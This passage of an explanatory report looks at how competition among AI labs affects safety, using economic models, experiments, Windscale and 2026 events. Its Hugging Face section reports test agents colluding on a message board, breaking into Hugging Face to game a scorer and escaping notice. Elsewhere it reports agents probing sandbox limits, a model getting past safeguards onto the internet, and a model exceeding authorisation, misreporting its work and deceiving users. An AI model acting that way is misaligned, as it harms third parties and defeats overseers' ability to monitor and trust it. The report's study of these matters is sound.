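Armstrong and colleagues expected enmity to raise the risk of disaster, but were surprised that information did too. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both.

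A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has to weigh a cut in precautions against the average chance that the cut would change the result. In this example, that chance is low enough that both teams take full precautions. When teams do know where they stand, some learn that they are comfortably ahead, but they cannot become more careful than they already were. Others learn that they are weak or that the race is close, and they reduce their precautions.

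The missile gap seems to suggest the opposite, but American planners assumed the worst when they knew nothing about their rival, whereas teams in the model go by the average. A leader that always assumes its rival has caught up acts as if its lead were zero, and the formula then gives a safety level of zero.

### The hazard each lab imposes on the others

In this model, every team loses its payoff if any team causes a disaster. A team that skimps on precautions therefore endangers its rivals too, but it considers only its own loss when deciding how careful to be. Gan (2026) quantified this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

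Gan follows three equal labs through a "takeoff" period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to customers.

In Gan's model, the danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI systems are, how fast they are improving and how much the labs have learned about safety. Delay gives safety research more time, and an extra year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so it does not always help, but it helps a great deal in Gan's baseline case. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability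 of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

If a lab waits one more month, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's potential gains. The first lab to arrive doesn't always win the prize, but a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. When the labs are level, the lower chance of winning reduces the lab's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent, bringing the total loss from a month's wait to 2.75 percent.

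The lab weighs this against the danger it avoids by waiting. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, so a lab that speeds up bears only a third of the expected damage. It will therefore wait only if the extra month reduces the hazard by three times 2.75 percent, which lowers H by about 0.083.

Under a shared rule, hurrying gains the labs nothing as a group, because one of them will win the prize whatever the pace. The rule also takes the whole hazard into account. Another month's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers H by as little as 0.0025. A racing lab would wait the extra month only if that lowered H by 33 times as much.

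| Arrangement in Gan's baseline | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose freely, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
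| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule comes close to a halt. The labs still finish in under six years because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. Gan chose the pace that is best for the labs jointly, without counting the customers who would wait longer for better models or everyone else a catastrophe would harm. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by only a year, most of the benefit disappears and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

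More safety work cannot replace a limit on speed. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs would put all the rest into capability, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent.

If one lab alone slows to the common-rule pace, it achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its two rivals slow down somewhat but keep racing, and either could still cause the catastrophe. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September 2026 and that sets no limit on speed.

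### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that arrived at them by judgment, so neither figure is a finding. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of the contest for the prize until the labs in the model chose to do so.

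Gan's claim that the contest supplies most of the pressure depends on the assumed racing speed. Impatience and the shared hazard together can justify a hurdle of only 0.0075, but racing at that speed requires about 0.083, so the fitting procedure had to assign the difference to the prize. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race this fast, but it doesn't provide evidence that the contest is that strong.

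The relative importance of the two forces also depends on which one is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will pursue any prize three times as hard.

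Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The group Samotsvety Forecasting gave that figure in 2022 for the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. With this starting point, a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. The racing lab's hurdle is 6.9 times that of the common rule, instead of 33 times. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, less than the shared hazard does.

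If the probability is below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed. Impatience and the shared hazard alone would push the labs past that speed, so the prize isn't needed to explain it. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that the model concerns a takeoff at full speed, so its probability should be higher than an estimate that also covers slower and safer futures. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher. The calibration also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because rushing through the dangerous period then substantially reduces exposure.

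The limited effect of one lab's restraint depends less on these choices. With three equal labs, two still create danger whatever the third does, and this would be true at almost any level of risk.

### More competitors, and what they do when one slows down

Gan finds that risk rises with the number of labs. With two labs racing, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, the probability is 75 percent. With four or five, each lab puts everything except the safety share into capability, and the probability reaches 81 percent. Gan scales the danger from each lab so that adding labs does not raise the risk if the pace stays the same, so the increase comes entirely from incentives. Each additional lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the fraction of the damage that each lab bears.

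Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

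There is also a critical number of firms above which reaching AGI does the firms more harm than good on average, yet they still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why executives who warn about AI keep spending billions on it, and why some ask for regulation that would bind their rivals too.

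In the 2013 model, adding teams always raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows everyone's. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. At an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities between 0 and 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. With capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. AI developers publish test scores and release products, so they know a good deal about one another's capabilities, and the exception probably does not apply to them.

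The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will slow down too if the firm can convince them it is serious. In Gan's model, rivals ease off a little if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it finishes first, and speed up if the prize is small. In that model's baseline, they don't react to a slight slowdown by one lab. Nobody has measured the prize well enough to say which case applies to AI companies.

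Limiting firms' resources also has mixed effects. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work alongside development. A cap on computing power could therefore be harmful when there are few firms but helpful when there are many.

### When competitors would rather stop

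At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives risk nothing by making such statements, and critics warn that government limits might mainly protect established firms. But if the two men meant what they said, the problem is coordination. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from this exchange and work out when firms could overcome that problem.

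*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while the best model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The firms may race, going at full speed forever, or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

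Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction v of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β) than if both slow down. When the hazard of racing is below this figure, the extra profit outweighs the danger and the firms race. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − v)α, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits. When the hazard is above this higher figure, the leader does better to slow down even if its rival will not, so the firms do not race permanently.

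When the hazard is between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and v is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they both paced themselves. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too, and that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

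A more dangerous technology can therefore be easier to control, because self-interest alone stops the race. The problem arises when a technology is dangerous enough that every firm wants a slower pace, but not dangerous enough that any firm will slow down alone. The firms in this model count only their lost profits, and they would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about harm to other people. Faster safety research also helps, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

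Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. If a new model stays secret for six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazards, pacing collapses if detection takes long enough, because the lead outweighs the punishment.

*Racing to Ruin* considers firms that can only stop permanently, and assumes that the danger comes from developing new AI models rather than from having them. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, both stop at some point. If firms take too long to notice, a firm gains little by stopping because its rival will continue for a long time before responding, so both may race until a disaster occurs.

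Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm doubt whether its rival would ever stop. When firms have little trust that their rival would, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop very rarely race forever. Better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

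These results concern a different kind of information from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, so the two need not conflict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is before choosing their precautions once, and that knowledge can make them reckless. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rival is doing and can respond to it, which allows them to reward restraint. An inspector who visits a laboratory would usually learn both its position in the race and its conduct.

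### Testing the idea on people

These results all follow from assumptions about what firms want. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple version of such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 338 remained in the main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of whether they understood the rules.

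Each participant acted as a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

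Unsafe moves put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time ran half that risk.

In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. But a player facing a completely safe opponent could win with a single Unsafe move. Over nine rounds in the 90 percent group, that move carried a 10 percent risk of losing everything and raised the expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. Players therefore had a strong incentive to take a little risk, even when the penalty for taking a lot was severe.

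From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90 percent. Willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured in a separate task, did not predict Unsafe choices, though they had expected it to.

People in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference of about 8 percentage points is a small to moderate effect, roughly a third of a standard deviation, and is only just statistically significant. It may not be due to the risk, because the researchers recruited this group later, in a separate wave, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The effect of the treatment was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality and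 other characteristics.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one. This is consistent with fear of a rival, but it could also arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. The preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, gives a ratio of about 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

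The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often only if they had chosen Safe in the previous round, and only in some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship is slightly in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in every group. Nobody played alone, or against a rival for a smaller prize, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful. An Unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, and losing was safe, so the experiment also leaves out the hazard at the centre of the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In an AI race, a cautious developer that loses could still suffer from the winner's mistake.

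AI companies differ from these players in other ways too. The players decided alone, in under two minutes, for a prize of £2, and after every round they saw exactly what their opponent had done and how much risk it had built up. An AI company has safety staff who can object, customers and regulators who can punish it, and far more money at stake, but it sees much less of what its rivals are doing.

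## How competitive pressure reaches testing and release decisions

In a company or a weapons programme, unlike in the experiment, a rival's progress reduces safety only through the decisions of several people. Leaders who hear that a competitor is close set an earlier date, and staff fit their tests into the time that remains. Managers move people and computing power to whatever has to be ready. If somebody objects, somebody more senior has to overrule them. Outsiders rarely see the whole sequence, but they can see much of it in a nuclear case from 1957, because the British government has since opened its files.

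### The Windscale fire

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets, even with allies. Britain then built its own bomb, using plutonium from two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. The builders worked under Cold War pressure, and safety sometimes came second to production targets, according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*.

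Each pile was a huge block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel, cooled by air that fans blew through it. Neutrons from the fuel knocked carbon atoms in the graphite out of place. At the piles' low temperatures, the atoms stayed out of place and stored energy, known as Wigner energy, which can start a fire if too much builds up. According to Sky History, the scientists did not foresee this. Once they noticed it, their only remedy was annealing, which meant heating the pile from time to time to release the energy.

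In 1954 Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well, so the piles had to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in addition to plutonium. Ministers were in a hurry because an international ban on nuclear tests might come before Britain had a weapon to test, and because a successful test might persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. Although the Soviet Union was the enemy, these two concerns largely set the deadline. To raise output, engineers made changes that the original design had not allowed for. They trimmed the metal fins that helped cool the fuel and loaded the piles with lithium alloy, which yields tritium but burns easily.

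On 7 October 1957 operators began to anneal Pile 1. Their instruments were placed for normal running and missed the hottest parts of the core during an anneal. The pile seemed to be cooling too early, so the operators heated it again. On 10 October they found the fuel on fire, and the next day they put it out with water, knowing this might cause an explosion. Filters on the chimney, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on when construction was well under way, caught part of the radioactive material. The authorities still confiscated milk from farms across 200 square miles, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. The article *Windscale fire* estimates 100 eventual deaths from cancer, though later health studies point to fewer, and ranks the fire as the worst nuclear accident in British history.

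Production pressure clearly explains the changes to the pile, but the designers might have missed the stored energy even if they had worked more slowly. Nobody has established whether uranium or one of the new lithium cartridges caught fire first. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) treats the fire as a lesson in how risks develop when engineers combine several complex systems into one. Haste makes such risks harder to find, because engineers can check each part quickly but need time to learn how the parts behave together.

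The hurry also helped the people who had ordered it get what they wanted. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear secrets again. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had withheld the full text of the official inquiry, partly because he feared it would make the Americans less willing to cooperate.

### Launch dates and testing time

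It is fairly easy to see how a rival's progress affects deadlines at AI companies. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model, and put other projects on hold to improve ChatGPT. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, has described a "three-horse race" with Google and Anthropic. TAO Daily's *Can speed and safety truly coexist in the AI race?* reports that a small OpenAI team built Codex, the company's programming agent, in seven weeks, often working until midnight. These accounts show that people hurried to build products, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone tested less.

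OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush through a new set of tests, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, because the company's leaders had already fixed the launch date. According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal carried, OpenAI invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. The timing suggests that competition with Google influenced the launch date, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

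The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside testers days for checks that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. This is the clearest evidence of shorter testing, but it concerns one company, relies on anonymous sources, and is now more than a year and a half old. Figures since 2025 are scarce, and developers publish test results much more readily than the number of days the tests took, so the trend across the industry is unknown.

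The length of a testing period can also be a misleading measure of how thorough the testing was, because software now does much of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of test agents within a few days, which no team of human testers could have matched in six months. But some problems appear only when a model runs for a long time. In those tests, OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to start probing the limits of its sandbox. A short test could easily miss this behavior in a model that customers will leave running for days.

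### People and computing power

There is less evidence that companies move resources away from safety work because of a rival. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, a co-leader of the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety had taken a back seat, and OpenAI disbanded the team (The National, *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat*, 2024). By that August, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that he thought those who left had given up one by one.

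In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

All this is consistent with a company that favours products over safety research, but it could have other explanations. Some staff left in 2024 after a bitter dispute over Altman's leadership, and a reorganisation can either spread safety work through a company or dilute it. The public evidence on computing power is a broken promise and a complaint from a manager who had resigned. Nobody outside the companies knows what share safety research gets today, which is one reason models such as Gan's rely on an assumed figure.

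### Was haste a cause of the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 incident is the best case for tracing the whole path from deadline to accident, because so many people have investigated it. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It ran them with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges, so that the results would show their full ability. The set includes 198 problems that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another through shared software, and turned that software into a message board.

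In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By then they could already produce the answers. They attacked to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not obtained legitimately.

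OpenAI did not notice for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were the intruders until 20 July.

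The strongest evidence for haste comes from two OpenAI employees who had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and according to the employees, they added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and its article appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The exchange is rare evidence of executives overruling an objection about testing to meet a deadline. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has channels for raising them.

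OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the attack is harder to interpret. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the message board, and those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the shared software had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. They took the software offline and spent that day and the next closing the gaps they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the warnings in its headline, and OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The company may have restarted within two days because it was in a hurry. Its engineers may also have believed they had repaired an ordinary fault, since the people in charge of incident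 response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

Several facts count against haste as the main cause. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no launch date depended on it. But a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the same tests, and pressure to release one model can weaken the monitoring of every model that shares its test system. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. This is a plausible explanation for the attacks, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped them.

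Other developers had similar accidents, which may have been ordinary mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta said a contractor, Irregular, had wrongly left their models with internet access during tests. People make such mistakes without competitive pressure, although companies in the same race may also all be hurrying. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether competitive pressure was a cause, because their six days at OpenAI were for studying what the agents did, not the company's own investigation or remedies.

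Haste therefore probably contributed to the weak monitoring that let the attack continue for days. There is weaker evidence that haste helped the agents escape, because they used software flaws that nobody had known about and that a slower company might also have missed.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks to strengthen its test systems and monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. The pause gives some idea of how much time more caution would have taken. Two weeks was not enough, because in September another model got past the new safeguards and onto the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again.

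### What employees say about the pressure

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

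More than a thousand insiders from competing AI companies signed the statement that competition makes it hard to slow down. They included senior figures such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Executives who set the pace of development have a reason to attribute it to competition, so the statement is less persuasive than testimony from people with nothing to gain. The statement also concerns the speed of development in general, and a company could develop models quickly and still test each one thoroughly.

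Some signatories made nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened a sudden acceleration of AI progress to a runaway chain reaction. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, cited the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report is evidence of restraint as well as alarm, since neither company had released the models. But keeping them internal may not reduce the risk much. Anthropic told Axios that a model is not safe merely because it is internal, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

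### When companies held back

Competitive pressure does not always decide whether a model is released. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them clearly what it had done. It also deceived users more often in tests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

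This is good evidence that a failed test can still stop a launch, even when a rival is releasing a product the same day. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back if doing so put it at a disadvantage and nobody was watching. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. It was under unusual scrutiny too, with a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week and Florida's attorney general asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed it by weeks but didn't put it out of the race.

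Some of the year's other delays were forced. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, Nolan reports. A late release is therefore evidence of a company's caution only if the company chose to delay it.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model looks more voluntary. In November 2026 it put off pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) by at least six weeks, until January. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did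 not see the delay as a disaster.

They may have been right that it changes little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so starting a training run six weeks late sets the company back by much less than six weeks.

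The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff. Lifland's group expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The model behind these figures has wide margins of error, but a waiting period should cause more delay than a pause before one training run, because it applies to every new model and slows the work that produces the next.

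Critics wanted a much longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach extreme capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks.

### Racing to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had tried to make safety something companies compete on, which he called a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how this is supposed to work. A company that behaves responsibly and still succeeds shows that others could do the same. It publishes its safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them, and its risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

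Amodei says that many recruits come to Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Competition usually pushes companies to loosen safeguards, but here a rival that fears losing its best researchers has a reason to add one.

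The evidence for a race to the top is mostly Amodei's own recollection, but the mechanism is believable and fits at least one case, in which Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI then did the same. Mowshowitz calls both promises excellent, though the evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. Recruits can respond only to what they hear about, so the race to the top should work best for visible practices such as published policies. The monitoring of internal tests, which failed at OpenAI in July, is nearly invisible from outside.

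Amodei admits that a company at the front has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying there. Mowshowitz objects that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces its rivals to compete on both. That might be worthwhile if the safest company were safe enough, but he thinks that even Anthropic's standards fall far short. Anthropic doesn't need to be in front either, since Amodei himself says that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. Mowshowitz also wonders whether job candidates praise Anthropic's practices partly to help them get hired. If so, rivals would overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

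Whether Anthropic's good example justifies its part in the race depends on what its rivals would do without it. If they would develop AI just as fast, Anthropic can set the example with almost no loss of time. If its models make them hurry, the example has to be worth the time lost. Nobody has measured how much the example influences rivals or how much the models speed them up. In his recent essays, Amodei still defends the race to the top, but he now thinks that the industry must also slow down, and he wants a law requiring it to.

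Aviation offers some support for his view. In 1952 the British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service, years ahead of its American rivals. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, and investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue. An improved Comet began transatlantic service in October 1958, the same month Boeing's 707 entered service, but the 707 far outsold it. Being first helped de Havilland little once passengers and airlines had lost confidence in the Comet. Flying has since become extremely safe, although manufacturers and airlines compete fiercely.

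Airliners are safe partly because regulators must approve them before they carry passengers, and because official investigators publish the causes of crashes, so competitors learn from one another's mistakes. But pressure from a rival can still lead a manufacturer to take shortcuts on safety. Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators grounded the plane. Boeing then lost billions of dollars, but the losses came too late to prevent the crashes.

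Market punishment after an accident would be useless against the worst AI accidents, since a catastrophe might leave no market to punish anyone. Developers and their customers could learn from lesser accidents, provided that people know who was responsible. The public learns within hours who built an airliner that crashed, but when Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

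## How AI safeguards have been loosened and tightened since 2025

Most of the safeguards that AI companies are publicly known to have loosened since 2025 are promises about future models. Dropping a promise to pause development has no effect until the company would have had to pause, whereas removing a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a biological weapon makes the product more dangerous immediately. Companies have also made promises depend on what their rivals do, or redefined how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. Governments have repealed rules that applied to every developer. Companies may have weakened more of the protections already in use than is publicly known, because outsiders can compare versions of a published policy but seldom see a filter or a test.

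### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Each higher level required stricter protections. Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, if its protections fell behind.

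Along with the promise, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective computing power (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and it also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

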